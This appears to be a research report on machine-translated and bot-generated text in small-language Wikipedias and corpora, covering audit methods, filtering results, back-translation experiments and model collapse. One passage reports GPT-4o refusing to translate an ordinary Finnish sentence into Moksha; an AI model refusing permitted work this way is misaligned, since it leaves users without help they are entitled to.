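The Wikipedia in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, is one of the largest, with 6.1 million articles. Tatariya and colleagues cite an estimate that bots created 99% of them. Most come from a program by Sverker Johansson, a Swedish linguist, that inserts facts about places and species from databases into sentence templates. The program does not translate anything. A person wrote the templates, so each sentence may be perfectly good Cebuano if its template is well written. But millions of the sentences are nearly identical, which makes the edition look far richer than it is and gives a model very little of the language's variety.

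In August 2020 a Reddit user showed that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written more than 20,000 articles on the Scots Wikipedia, about a third of the edition. The teenager had started at the age of 12 and used no translation system, working mostly by replacing words in English sentences with ones from an online dictionary. The articles had stood for years, and Scots is close enough to English that they looked convincing to outsiders.

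These causes can occur together, as in the Yoruba edition. An earlier study cited by Tatariya and colleagues found that much of it was written by people who were apparently not native speakers and who left out the accents and dots that distinguish one word from another. The edition also has thousands of placeholder pages. In the Greenlandic edition, non-speakers and machine translation often contributed to the same article, since people who don't know a language have good reason to use machine translation but can't check the output.

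An auditor needs to separate these causes because they need different fixes. Software finds template pages easily. It takes a speaker to recognise invented Scots, but the page history then shows which account wrote it, and one decision can deal with 20,000 articles. Machine translations come from many accounts and tools, and the better ones are hard even for speakers to spot.

### What automatic filters remove

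Tatariya and colleagues ran every non-English Wikipedia through cleaning steps that developers normally apply to raw web text. They reasoned that a carefully edited encyclopedia should lose very little.

The first step of the audit was to delete characters from the wrong writing system, such as Latin letters in Cherokee. This can remove untranslated passages. The Assamese article on Alexander Fleming, for example, was mostly a copy of the English one. The second step was to delete articles whose text exactly matched another's. In Dagbani, a language spoken in Ghana, articles on 48 places had the same text.

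Finally, they looked for near-duplicates. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of short text fragments in two articles, their similarity is the number of fragments they share divided by the number of different fragments in both together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

When two articles scored above 0.85, the team discarded one of them. Two articles with 100 fragments each and 95 in common score 95/105, or 0.90, so one would be discarded. With 90 in common, they score 90/110, or 0.82, and both would be kept. This step caught articles in the Pangasinan edition about regions of the Philippines that differ only in the name and census figures. It can miss articles built from very short templates, because changing the name changes a large part of the text.

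| Step | Articles removed | Characters removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong writing system | 0.01% | 3.33% |
| Exact duplicates | 1% | 0.16% |
| Near-duplicates | 28.33% | 8.18% |
| All steps | 29.36% | 11.68% |

Almost all the lost articles were near-duplicates. They were less than a third of the average length, so the loss is much smaller when measured in characters. Some editions lost far more than the average. Near-duplicate filtering removed 80% of the Cebuano articles and 47% of the Swedish ones, many of which also come from bots. The Yoruba edition lost almost 60% of its articles as exact duplicates, many of which contained only one word, the heading for "Reference".

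The team then sorted the editions into four levels by how much text survived, with level 1 losing the least. Level 1 includes 113 editions, about a third of all Wikipedias, in languages with the fewest digital resources. Irish and Breton are in level 1, while Swedish and Vietnamese, which have far more articles, are in level 3. An edition's size is therefore a poor guide to how repetitive it is.

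But Greenlandic and Scots are also in level 1. Inuktitut is in level 2, and Basque is in level 3 because it contains many near-identical articles, although it has an active community of writers and readers would probably prefer it to the Greenlandic edition. The filters detect repetition and foreign letters, so a unique article of machine-generated nonsense in the right alphabet passes them all. In languages that use the Latin alphabet, they also miss whole paragraphs of English. A place in level 1 may mean that an edition has good editors, as Tatariya and colleagues suggest, or only that nobody has run a bot on it.

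The levels are consistent with other measures of bot activity. Editions with a larger estimated share of bot articles tended to have a smaller share of their content survive filtering (a correlation of −0.56, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). A corpus builder can use the levels to find template text, but they give almost no information about machine translation.

### What filtering did to models

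If the discarded articles were worthless, models should do as well without them. To test this, Tatariya and colleagues trained small models from scratch in 50 languages, once on the full edition and once on the filtered one, and scored them on sorting sentences by topic. They also further trained XLM-R, an existing multilingual model, on Wikipedias in languages it had not seen before. They tested these versions on the same topic task and on multiple-choice reading questions, where guessing gives a score of 0.25.

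| Test | Editions | No added Wikipedia text | Full edition | Filtered edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics, small models | Level 1 | – | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Topics, small models | Level 3 | – | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Topics, XLM-R | Level 1 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Topics, XLM-R | Level 3 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Reading, XLM-R | 17 languages | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Filtering barely lowered performance on average, and it improved results on the reading questions in all but one language, but a score of 0.30 is only slightly better than guessing. In the XLM-R topic results, an unfiltered edition was better than no Wikipedia at all, even in level 3.

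Averages hide some large differences between languages. The small Cebuano model improved from 0.39 to 0.51 when the team removed the duplicates. In Acehnese, an Indonesian language with about 13,000 articles, filtering removed more than half of the articles, and the score fell from 0.27 to 0.15 because too little text was left to learn from. When the team started from XLM-R, which had already been trained on other languages, filtering the same edition raised the score from 0.45 to 0.53. Whether a small edition can be strictly filtered without lowering the score thus seems to depend on what the model has already learned.

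The team also trained small models on random selections of articles, matched in size to the filtered editions. These models did much worse than those trained on the filtered text, but this is not convincing evidence that the filters had kept the good articles, because the gap was not small even where the filters removed little.

In level 1, where a matched selection contains most of the edition, the average score still dropped from 0.61 to 0.51. Something besides article quality probably lowered the scores of the random selections.

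These models analyze text but do not generate it. A model can learn to recognize a sentence about sport even from ungrammatical text, so the tests are weak evidence of how well a chatbot trained on the same articles would write. The filters mostly removed templates, so the experiments compare repetitive editions with less repetitive ones and do not establish the effect of machine-translated articles.

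Nobody appears to have traced a particular mistake in a model's output to a particular Wikipedia, though it should be possible. A researcher could pick a word that a translator invented for a Wikipedia article, confirm that it appeared nowhere on the web before then, and check whether models started using it after their developers collected the article. Training two models, one with that Wikipedia edition and one without, would give stronger evidence. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that bad articles have damaged real products in these languages remains a reasonable inference from how models learn.

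### What the rules can do

English Wikipedia tightened its rules on AI twice in 2026. The first change concerned the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles. Editors found that some of its translators were using language models and adding statements that the cited sources did not support. Editors decided that a translator who receives four valid warnings for this within six months will lose editing rights at the next offence. Other editors can then delete that translator's work unless someone in good standing takes responsibility for it.

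In March 2026 the English Wikipedia went further and banned using language models to generate or rewrite articles. Editors may still use a model to translate an article from another Wikipedia into English if they know both languages well enough to check the result.

Neither rule protects Greenlandic or Igbo, because each edition sets its own policy and the English rules cover text translated into English. Small editions mostly have trouble with text translated from English. The requirement to know both languages would suit them well, but they need editors to enforce it. English Wikipedia has thousands of active editors who can recognise bad English, while the Greenlandic edition had only Wehr to check its Greenlandic. Volunteers from other editions help by removing obvious vandalism, but they usually can't read the language, so they can't tell a good article from a fluent-looking fake.

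Some measures need less labour. Wikipedia's translation tool records how much of the machine's draft a user has changed, and it can block translations that are almost unchanged. An edition can ask for a stricter limit. The limit doesn't catch text that someone translates elsewhere and pastes in, as apparently happened in Greenlandic. A small edition could also hold drafts from new accounts in a separate area until a speaker approves them. That would slow the edition's growth, and with only one or two reviewers might stop it altogether, but this would still be better for the corpus than adding nonsense.

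### How to carry out an audit

The first step is to list the accounts that have added the most text and find out which belong to people who know the language. Editors often state this on their user pages, and in a small community someone will usually know. On Scots Wikipedia, checking the single most productive account would have uncovered the problem years earlier. This step also shows how many competent speakers have written anything at all, which was the number that mattered most in the Greenlandic decision.

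Next, the auditor runs the duplicate and writing-system filters and sets aside what they catch. The auditor then draws a random sample from the remaining articles, sampling the most productive accounts separately so that one person's habits don't decide the result. Two hundred articles are enough for a first estimate. If 30% of them are bad, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way.

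Good speakers of the language should then read the sample, with the double reading and test passages that any audit of web text needs. They should not see who wrote an article, and they should not judge their own work. The auditor should ask them whether the text is acceptable before asking what went wrong, because they will agree with one another more often on the first question. The auditor should open the page history to look for the cause only after they have answered both.

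| Likely cause | Signs in the text | Signs in the page history |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Strings of letters that aren't words, absurd numbers, a word translated in the wrong sense, sentences that follow another edition's article one by one | A long article added in a single edit, or a label from the translation tool |
| Template bot | The same sentences on many pages with different names and figures | An account marked as a bot, or hundreds of new pages in a day |
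| Writer who doesn't know the language | Majority-language word order filled with dictionary words, missing accents | The same mistakes in everything one account has written |

None of these signs proves that an article was machine-translated. Careful human translators also follow the original sentence by sentence, and native speakers may leave out accents because their keyboards lack them. If an article matches an old version of the English page and was added before any software could translate into the language, a person probably translated it. An audit should record the cause as unclear when the evidence doesn't settle it.

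The measured share of machine-translated text depends heavily on whether an audit counts articles or words, and on whether it includes bot pages. A hypothetical edition might have 6,000 bot pages of 40 words each and 4,000 ordinary articles of 300 words each. The bot pages make up 60% of the articles but only 17% of the words. If half of the ordinary articles are machine translated, machine translation accounts for 20% of all articles, 42% of all words and 50% of the words left after a corpus builder removes the bot pages. All three figures are correct, but the last is the one to use for training a model. It is the highest because removing the bot pages leaves the machine translations in the corpus.

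The auditor should publish a list of the rejected articles, with the exact version of each that the speakers read. Wikipedia's editors can then repair or delete those articles, and developers can exclude them from copies of the Wikipedia they made before the audit.

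## Testing what machine-translated text does to a model

After an audit, a corpus builder knows roughly how much of a corpus is machine translated but still has to decide whether to discard that text. The decision depends on how the text affects a model trained on it once. Whether the damage grows as later models train on the output of earlier ones is a separate question. Experiments with a single round of training variously support keeping and discarding the text. Some compare machine-translated text with the same amount of native text, while others compare it with having very little text, which is closer to the choice available for most small languages.

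### How good translation into small languages is

Alastruey and colleagues asked people to rate translations by Meta's 2026 system and by the strongest competing open model on a scale of 1 to 5, where 4 is "really good". An average above 2.5 means, roughly, that the translations preserve the core meaning of most sentences. In the table, "larger" languages have at least a million sentence pairs and "smaller" ones have fewer.

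| Translation | Language pairs rated | Meta's system | Strongest competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger to larger | 16 | 4.03 | 3.45 |
| Smaller to larger | 15 | 3.26 | 2.69 |
| Larger to smaller | 18 | 2.99 | 1.61 |
| Smaller to smaller | 8 | 2.96 | 2.66 |

Translation from larger languages into smaller ones, the kind that fills small corpora, improved the most. Its average score rose from 1.61, a level at which output is mostly useless, to 2.99, at which it usually makes sense but is not good. That level of quality is the most dangerous for the data loop. Despite the higher average, most of both systems' translations from Spanish into Tzotzil, a Mayan language of Mexico, got the lowest possible score.

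These systems still translate from small languages more easily than into them. Alastruey and colleagues estimate that their system reaches the 2.5 mark from about 440 languages into English, twice as many as Meta's earlier system. They give no equivalent count for translation out of English. Their comparisons also leave out closed commercial models, so the best publicly available translation may be better than these figures suggest.

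Outside tests of older systems found the same imbalance. In *Language Model Priors and Data Augmentation Strategies for Low-resource Machine Translation*, Sälevä and Lignos (2024) tested MADLAD-400, a 2023 system that supports Finnish and Northern Sámi, an Indigenous language with about 25,000 speakers. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. MADLAD-400 scored 8.0 from Sámi into Finnish and 1.9 from Finnish into Sámi. A small system they trained for this language pair alone scored 41.8 into Sámi on the same test, which shows that better translation into Sámi was possible.

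Some models refuse to translate. *Evaluating OpenAI GPT Models for Translation of Endangered Uralic Languages* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o declined to translate a Finnish sentence into Moksha, a related language spoken in Russia, while the older GPT-4 translated it reasonably faithfully. A refusal frustrates the user but adds no bad text to the web.

### Why the scores mislead

Most published scores come from a few public test sets, and a model that has trained on the answers can score well without being able to translate. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Bloomz, a multilingual model known to have trained on FLORES-200, a test set with the same sentences in about 200 languages. On FLORES-200, Bloomz had BLEU scores between 40 and 90 when translating into Tamil, Malayalam and Odia, but on two other test sets it scored close to zero from English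 into the same languages. It had memorised the FLORES sentences in those languages and could produce them even from badly garbled source sentences.

Leaked test data in one language pair can raise scores in others, because FLORES contains the same sentences in every language. Tan and colleagues deliberately over-trained a second model, Llama 3.1, on FLORES sentences paired with English. Its BLEU scores rose by up to 16 points on language pairs that were not in that training. But COMET, a learned measure of whether the meaning is right, fell for every target language except Māori and Xhosa, so BLEU alone would have made the damaged model look better.

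Tan and colleagues suggest checking for memorisation by replacing the names of people and places in the test sentences. Replacing all the names lowered Bloomz's score by 10 to 20 points, but it also lowered Llama's by about 10, at least partly because the team still compared the output with translations containing the old names. The check therefore needs a comparison model that has not seen the test sentences. A language office would get a clearer answer by commissioning a hundred new sentences with translations and keeping them off the web.

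The Bible is the only available test for most of the 1,600 languages in Meta's system. Alastruey and colleagues set aside the Gospel of John for testing, but they acknowledge that models may have been trained on it.

New test sentences don't help if the scoring method is unreliable in the language. Automatic measures often fail to detect even a translation into the wrong language, so Alastruey and colleagues multiplied the measures' scores by a language detector's confidence that the output was in the right language. That did not solve the problem for Egyptian Arabic, where human raters marked down translations into Modern Standard Arabic and the automatic measures did not. In another example, a system translated the Swedish word for "cucumber" into English as "tomato", and lost fewer points than a human rater would have deducted because the rest of the sentence was right.

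The team also compared the measures with human ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that a measure ranks translations exactly as people do. The best measure reached 0.62 for translation between languages with at least 50 million sentence pairs, and 0.47 for translation from those languages into all others. Alastruey and colleagues acknowledge that none of their measures can adequately assess grammar, fluency or naturalness in the smallest languages. Their figure of about 1,200 languages that the system can write is therefore weak evidence of how well it writes them.

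BLEU has a further weakness in languages that build long words from many parts, such as Greenlandic. One wrong ending makes the whole word count as an error, so a fairly good translation can get a low score. Measures that compare sequences of characters, such as chrF, give partial credit for such a word.

### How translated text differs from native text

A text can consist entirely of correct sentences and still be a poor sample of its language. Basque verbs show who is acting, so speakers normally leave out *nik* ("I") when they say *liburua erosi dut* ("I have bought the book"), and add it for emphasis. A translator who follows the English closely might write *nik* every time. Each sentence would be correct, but a model trained on thousands of them would learn to use pronouns in Basque about as often as English does.

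Both machine translation systems and human translators produce translationese. Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, summarises decades of research that found translations tend to be simpler, more explicit and more conventional than native writing. Simple software can often identify the language a text was translated from.

Machine translation can be even more literal. In one example from Alastruey and colleagues, a Swedish speaker who has left a purse at work asks someone to please bring it along, and the system translates the request as "take it kindly".

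Translation software also reduces variety by choosing the most probable translation. Suppose "president" is translated in a system's training text as the masculine *président* nine times out of ten and as the feminine *présidente* once. A system that always picks the likelier word will write *président* every time, so the feminine form disappears from its output.

Vanmassenhove and co-authors documented this tendency in 2019 and 2021. Both older statistical systems and newer neural ones favoured frequent words and word forms. In the 2021 experiments, the systems overused *président*, and the feminine plural *présidentes* vanished from their output. Vanmassenhove cites that loss as an example of how repeated training can eliminate rare forms. A reader of any one translation would probably not have noticed the loss, because a text need not contain the word.

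Newer language models translate less literally, but their output still seems to have less variety than native text. Kunz counted the different word forms in 100-megabyte samples. Native English web text had about 836,000, while English that a 2025 model had translated from 24 other languages had between 351,000 and 611,000, depending on the source language. Translation may not account for the whole difference, because some of the source collections cover fewer subjects and a translation system probably corrects misspellings that would count as extra forms in native text.

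### Why back-translation works

Back-translation is the best-established use of machine output in training. Sälevä and Lignos's work on Finnish and Northern Sámi shows how it proceeds:

1. They started with 25,106 sentence pairs and trained systems to translate from Sámi into Finnish, the reverse of the direction they wanted.
2. These systems translated about 460,000 Sámi sentences, for which no Finnish version existed, into Finnish.
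3. They paired each machine-made Finnish sentence with the Sámi sentence it came from.
4. They trained the final system, from Finnish into Sámi, on these pairs together with the original ones.

The pairs help because the machine's mistakes are only in the input. Let $y$ be a native Sámi sentence and $\hat{x}$ its machine translation into Finnish. Training lowers the penalty

$$-\log p(y \mid \hat{x})$$

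which depends on how well the system predicts each word of $y$. The mistakes are not completely harmless, though. Bad Finnish in $\hat{x}$ makes the prediction harder, and if the reverse system leaves out part of a sentence, the pair rewards the final system for writing something that its input does not contain.

Forward translation does the opposite. A machine translates a native Finnish sentence $x$ into Sámi, $\hat{y}$. The penalty is then $-\log p(\hat{y} \mid x)$, so the system learns to reproduce the machine's Sámi, including its mistakes. Sälevä and Lignos also tried this, with roughly a million Finnish sentences. The table gives BLEU scores for translation from Finnish into Sámi.

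| Training data | Web test | News test |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 26.9 | 8.4 |
| Original pairs and forward translation | 25.9 | 9.0 |
| Original pairs and back-translation | 41.8 | 15.0 |
| The same, with back-translated sentences tagged | 41.7 | 19.2 |
| Original pairs, back-translation and forward translation | 39.0 | 17.9 |

In this experiment, back-translation added 15 points on the web test. Forward translation, which trained the model on bad target text, lowered the score by only one point, even though machine-written sentences outnumbered the original pairs by about 36 to 1.

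The news results are less reliable because the news test has only 151 sentences. Sälevä and Lignos also ran each experiment only once. Forward translation may have scored lower on the web test because the Finnish sentences were general web text, while the test came largely from political documents.

Alastruey and colleagues at Meta found a similar benefit across many languages. When they added back-translated sentences to a model's training data, its chrF++ score for translation into the smallest languages they tested rose from 20.0 to 24.3. (The score measures overlapping characters and words, from 0 to 100.) Results for these languages were best when back-translation supplied 10–20% of the training tokens. With larger shares, translation from these languages into English got worse again.

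Much of this depends on the supposedly native side being native. Alastruey and colleagues took it from web crawls, and the filters they describe check the language, the length and whether the two sentences match in meaning. A fluent machine translation would pass all three. If a third of the Irish pages in a crawl are machine translations, a system trained with back-translation will learn from them as examples of good Irish.

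A similar caution applies to FineTranslations, a 2026 collection of machine translations into English from the FineWeb2 web corpus. Pairing each English translation with its original gives the arrangement that back-translation needs, but the quality of the original depends on the crawl it came from.

Machine translation on the web usually has the same form as forward translation. For example, a plug-in may translate a hotel's human-written English page into Irish. Mining software may then pair sentences from the two versions, and an English-to-Irish system trained on those pairs will learn to imitate the plug-in. The same pairs are much less dangerous in training an Irish-to-English system, because the machine-translated Irish is only the input. A corpus builder who knows which language was machine-translated can therefore keep the pairs for training systems that translate from that language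 and drop them for systems that translate into it.

### When translated text helps a language model

A general language model does not train on separate inputs and outputs, so translation mistakes cannot be confined to the input. It learns to write like all the machine-translated text in its corpus, yet the results are better than one might expect.

Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, trained small models from scratch in Indonesian and Tamil. One set of models trained only on native text. Another trained only on translations of English web pages, books and encyclopedia articles, made with a freely available system. A third trained on the translations first and then on some native text.

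| Training text, in billions of tokens | Indonesian | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| Native only | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Translated only | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Translated, then native | 2.9, then 1.0 | 4.8, then 2.5 |

They tested whether the models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, and whether the models could classify sentiment, recognise when one sentence follows from another (inference) and, in Indonesian, detect abusive language. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for their largest models, which had 774 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

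| Test | Native only | Translated only | Translated, then native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian grammar | 57.4 | 49.7 | 54.5 |
| Indonesian sentiment | 63.7 | 62.6 | 63.7 |
| Indonesian inference | 56.6 | 61.6 | 61.4 |
| Indonesian abuse | 54.7 | 45.2 | 48.3 |
| Tamil grammar | 70.9 | 62.8 | 72.8 |
| Tamil sentiment | 86.2 | 90.6 | 92.1 |
| Tamil inference | 43.4 | 43.6 | 45.6 |

Models trained on translated text and then native text equalled or beat the native-only models on five of the seven tests, using a quarter to a half as much native text. The native-only models still did better on Indonesian grammar and on detecting abuse, which depends on knowing what people in a particular place find offensive.

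Some of these comparisons favour translated text. Velasco and Roque fine-tuned every model for the sentiment, inference and abuse tests on examples machine-translated from English, which may have suited models that had already learned from such text. The grammar test avoids that problem, but its scores are noisy. Random guessing scores 50%, and the middle-sized model trained on native Tamil text scored nine points below the smallest. In Tamil, the combined training also used more text in total.

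The more convincing result is that models trained first on translations predicted unseen native text better, in both languages, than models given the same amount of native text but no translations. In Tamil they also beat the best model trained on twice as much native text. This is surprising because the Tamil translator had a BLEU score of only 4.6 on a standard test. BLEU heavily penalizes errors in Tamil's long words, but even allowing for that, the translator was apparently poor. Its translations still seem to have given the models a useful start.

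Velasco and Roque also tried having a language model simplify the English before translation, hoping to reduce mistakes. The simplified English had about a quarter fewer distinct words. The resulting models predicted native text less well at every size, so variety in the source text apparently mattered more than ease of translation.

*Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes translating about 100 billion tokens of educational English web pages, one sentence at a time, into nine languages, including the minority language Welsh. The researchers chose a small version of Meta's earlier translation system to test how well a model could learn from low-quality translations. The resulting dataset, TransWebEdu, has 1.7 trillion tokens, including the English. Each language took at most a week to produce on a single high-end processor,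 so anyone could now generate more Welsh text than all Welsh writers have produced, at little cost.

The team trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on this corpus and gave it multiple-choice tests of science, common sense and reading.

| Language | Model trained on TransWebEdu | Best other model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Welsh | 38.7% | 37.1% |
| Swahili | 44.4% | 40.6% |
| Indonesian | 47.5% | 49.4% |
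| French | 46.1% | 49.8% |
| English | 56.3% | 62.9% |

The model came first in Welsh and Swahili, the two languages with the least text, and trailed its rivals in languages where they had plenty of text. Its lead in Welsh was small. Even Pythia, which was trained mainly on English and had almost no Welsh, scored 31.6% in Welsh, so training on 100 billion tokens' worth of translated pages added about seven points.

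Wang and colleagues' main comparison is with other groups' models, which differ in size, design and training data, so it can't separate the effect of translated language from the effect of good educational content. Most of the tests are also adapted from English ones, and a model can choose the right answer to a question about photosynthesis even when that answer is worded in a way no Welsh speaker would write.

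### When native text wins

Kunz tested language rather than knowledge and kept the amount of text the same. The models trained on English text from FineTranslations, translated from 24 languages including Swedish, Tamil, Maltese and Northern Sámi. Translating into English rather than out of it allowed Kunz to use the detailed tests that exist for English. Each model had 125 million parameters and trained on either 100 megabytes or one gigabyte of text. Kunz compared them with models of the same size trained on native English.

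The results are given as perplexity, the exponential of the average penalty per token. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. After training on one gigabyte of text, the native model had a perplexity of 15.3 on ordinary English web text. The models trained on translated text ranged from 21.0 for Swedish to 26.0 for Ukrainian. This range excludes five languages that had less than a gigabyte of text to translate.

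Part of that gap arises because the native model was trained and tested on text from the same web corpus. But the models trained on translated text also did worse on travel guides, textbooks and news. On news, the native model had a perplexity of 11.8 and the best of the others had 13.3.

To test grammar, Kunz used pairs of sentences that differ by one error and counted how often a model assigned the correct one a higher probability. At 100 megabytes, the models trained on translated text scored between 63% and 68%, and the model trained on native text fell within that range. At one gigabyte, the native model scored about 75% and every translated model did worse, from 74.4% for Swedish down to 69.0% for Javanese among the languages with enough text. A small trial can therefore miss the damage, because at 100 megabytes all the models were still learning basics that can be learned as well from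 translated text as from native text.

These figures may be optimistic for small languages, because machines translate into English better than into almost any other language. Kunz also cites work in which models trained to follow translated instructions developed weaker preferences for natural and idiomatic language. So translated text could affect a model's style even if it makes up only the last, small part of training.

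### What decides the result

The experiments are more consistent than they seem. Replacing native text with an equal amount of machine translation makes a model worse at the language, but adding machine translation to a small amount of native text often makes it better. A developer building a corpus therefore needs to know whether machine translations are replacing native text or adding to it. They replace it if the developer collects a fixed number of tokens per language, and add to it if the developer uses all the text available.

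The gain depends on how much native text is available. Velasco and Roque's final stage used a billion native tokens in Indonesian. Builders could try the same approach in Basque and Galician, which each have about three billion tokens of web text, though not all of it is native. A language with a few thousand web pages would allow only a very short final stage, and nobody yet knows whether that would correct what the model had learned from translations.

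In Kunz's experiment, models predicted native English much better when the translator was good at the source language (a correlation of about −0.8 between translation score and perplexity). Translation quality hardly affected the grammar results, which depended more on how closely the source language's sentence structure resembled English (a correlation of 0.61 at one gigabyte). This suggests that Portuguese is a better source than English for translation into Galician. But using a closely related source language also has a risk. A system translating from Spanish into Asturian can slip into Spanish, and few readers or filters would detect it.

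Training on native text last seems to help. After the final native stage, Velasco and Roque's models improved on the grammar test by 3 to 7 points in Indonesian and by 3 to 11 in Tamil. This is probably because the most recent training influences a model most, so native text can overwrite some of the translationese. However, the experiment did not compare different orders of the same text. Some of the improvement must come from having any native text at all, and mixing native and translated text from the start might work nearly as well.

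These methods work only when the builder knows which text is translated. Velasco and Roque had made the translations themselves, so they could put the native text last. Sälevä and Lignos could put a tag in front of each synthetic sentence, which left the web score unchanged and raised the news score by four points. The tag lets a system learn the patterns of machine-made text separately from those of human text. Machine translation collected by accident has no tag, so a builder has to detect it before moving it to the start of training, limiting its share or removing it.

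Machine translation that enters a corpus by accident is probably worse in other ways too. Wang and colleagues started from educational pages, and Velasco and Roque filtered their translations. The web contains advertising articles and betting pages translated by many systems, some of them decades old. None of these experiments trained a model on the machine translations that a crawl finds in a small language. Their good results show that deliberate translation can be useful, but they are only weak evidence that the machine text already in a corpus is harmless.

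### A test for a small team

A language office with one programmer, a good graphics card and a few willing speakers can measure the effect in its own language. It needs three collections of text:

- **Native training text** from sources it trusts, such as newspapers and publishers.
- **Machine-translated text** from the web, identified by traces of translation plug-ins or by sites known to use them. Fresh translations from today's best system would answer a different question, namely whether to make more text on purpose.
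- **Native test text** that has never been online, in several genres. Recent letters, school essays and radio transcripts would do, with the writers' permission.

The programmer first trains three small models, on a quarter, a half and all of the native text, to measure how quickly the average penalty on the test text falls as native text increases. A fourth model trains on half of the native text mixed with the machine translations. A fifth trains on the same material with the native text last, and a sixth on the mixture with a tag at the start of each translated document. All the models need the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, or their penalties can't be compared. Each run should stop when the penalty on a separate set of native text stops falling. Training each of the six versions three times, to show how much the results vary by chance, takes 18 runs. At 125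 million parameters, the size Kunz used, they should take days.

The results give a price for machine-translated text in native words. Suppose, as an invented example, that the average penalty is 4.10 after training on 10 million native words, 3.85 after 20 million and 3.60 after 40 million. Each doubling lowers it by 0.25. A model trained on 20 million native words and 40 million machine-translated ones gets 3.72. The amount of native text that would have given the same result is

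$$20 \text{ million} \times 2^{(3.85 - 3.72)/0.25} \approx 29 \text{ million}$$

The 40 million machine-translated words were therefore worth about 9 million native ones. If the penalty had been 3.90, the same formula would have given 17 million, and the builder would have done better to delete the translations.

| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| The mixture is worse than the native half alone, whatever the order | Remove the machine translations |
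| The mixture is worse, but putting native text last makes it better than the native half alone | Keep the translations for the first stage of training |
| The tag improves the mixture | Label translated text in the published corpus |
| The mixture is better in some genres and worse in others | Decide by what the model is for |

The average penalty is a poor measure of how a model handles rare forms, so speakers should also write pairs of sentences, one correct and one with a typical mistake, for constructions that translators get wrong. With 500 pairs and a score near 70%, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, which could hide a difference as large as most of those Kunz found. With 2,000 pairs, the margin is about 2 points. Comparing the models' answers pair by pair narrows it further.

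Models this small write too badly for anyone to judge their style. To test style, the programmer can further train an existing open multilingual model on the same versions of the corpus. Speakers then read samples of its writing without knowing which version produced them. The programmer should also run the other tests on the multilingual model, since the same text can help one kind of model and hurt another, as filtering did with the Acehnese Wikipedia. If the results differ between the two kinds, the office should rely on those from the multilingual model, because most developers building for a small language will start from one.

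## Working out whether errors build up from one model to the next

When training on machine translations makes one model worse, errors build up only if that model's output makes the next model even worse. Most research on model collapse relies on mathematics and small experiments with English text or images.

Researchers agree that quality falls when each model learns only from the previous model's output. They disagree about how much harm machine text does when the original human text stays in the corpus, as it usually does on the web.

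### How copying loses information

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought the idea to a wide audience with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They divide collapse into two stages. The models first lose the rare cases in the tail of the data distribution. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and is often much less varied.

Three kinds of error drive the process. The first is sampling error, which comes from using a finite amount of text. Some rare words fail to appear in a model's output by chance, so the next model can't learn them. The second comes from models that are too simple for the data. If sentence lengths cluster around 5 words and around 25, a model that can represent only one cluster will produce many sentences of about 15 words, which hardly anyone writes. The third comes from imperfect training, which may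 produce a poor model even with unlimited text. A larger corpus reduces sampling error but does not eliminate the other two.

To test the idea on language, the team further trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on English Wikipedia text. They then gave the model 64-token passages, and it generated the next 64 tokens for each, using a search method that favours probable continuations, until it had produced as much text as the original. The team trained the next model on this generated text and repeated the process.

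After training on the real text, the first model had an average perplexity of 34, down from 115. Later generations did worse. Shumailov and colleagues put the decline at "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise of that many points or a rise from 20 to 28. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), who criticise the experiment in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, say perplexity rose and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. On any reading, the later models stayed well below 115, so they learned a good deal from machine text. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the real text, the decline was minor.

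Individual passages could still be absurd. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about church architecture, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the team penalised repeated phrases to rule out repetition as the cause, perplexity doubled.

### A bell curve fitted to its own output

The simplest mathematical case shows how variety can disappear through sampling alone. Suppose sentence lengths in a language follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, where the variance measures how much the lengths differ. A model sees $n$ sentences, takes their average $\bar{x}$, and estimates the variance as the average squared distance from it:

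$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

Measured from the true mean $\mu$, the average squared distance would be $\sigma^2$ in expectation. But the model measures from the sample's own average, which lies closer to the sample than $\mu$ does. The expected squared gap between $\bar{x}$ and $\mu$ is $\sigma^2/n$, and the estimate falls short by exactly that amount:

$$E[\hat{\sigma}^2] = \sigma^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{n} = \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

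The next model draws $n$ new lengths from the fitted curve and repeats the estimate, so the expected variance shrinks by the same factor again. After $k$ rounds it is $\sigma^2(1 - 1/n)^k$, which halves the original variance after about $0.69n$ rounds.

| Sentences per round | Variance lost per round | Rounds until half is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 69 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | about 6,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 690,000 |

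The average variance shrinks because the estimate divides by $n$. Dividing by $n - 1$, as statisticians often do, corrects the shortfall and keeps the expected variance constant. But the variance of each run still shrinks to zero eventually, as Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*. The average stays constant because a few runs become very wide by chance while most shrink. With 100 sentences per round, a rough calculation suggests that the typical run loses half its variance in about 69 rounds.

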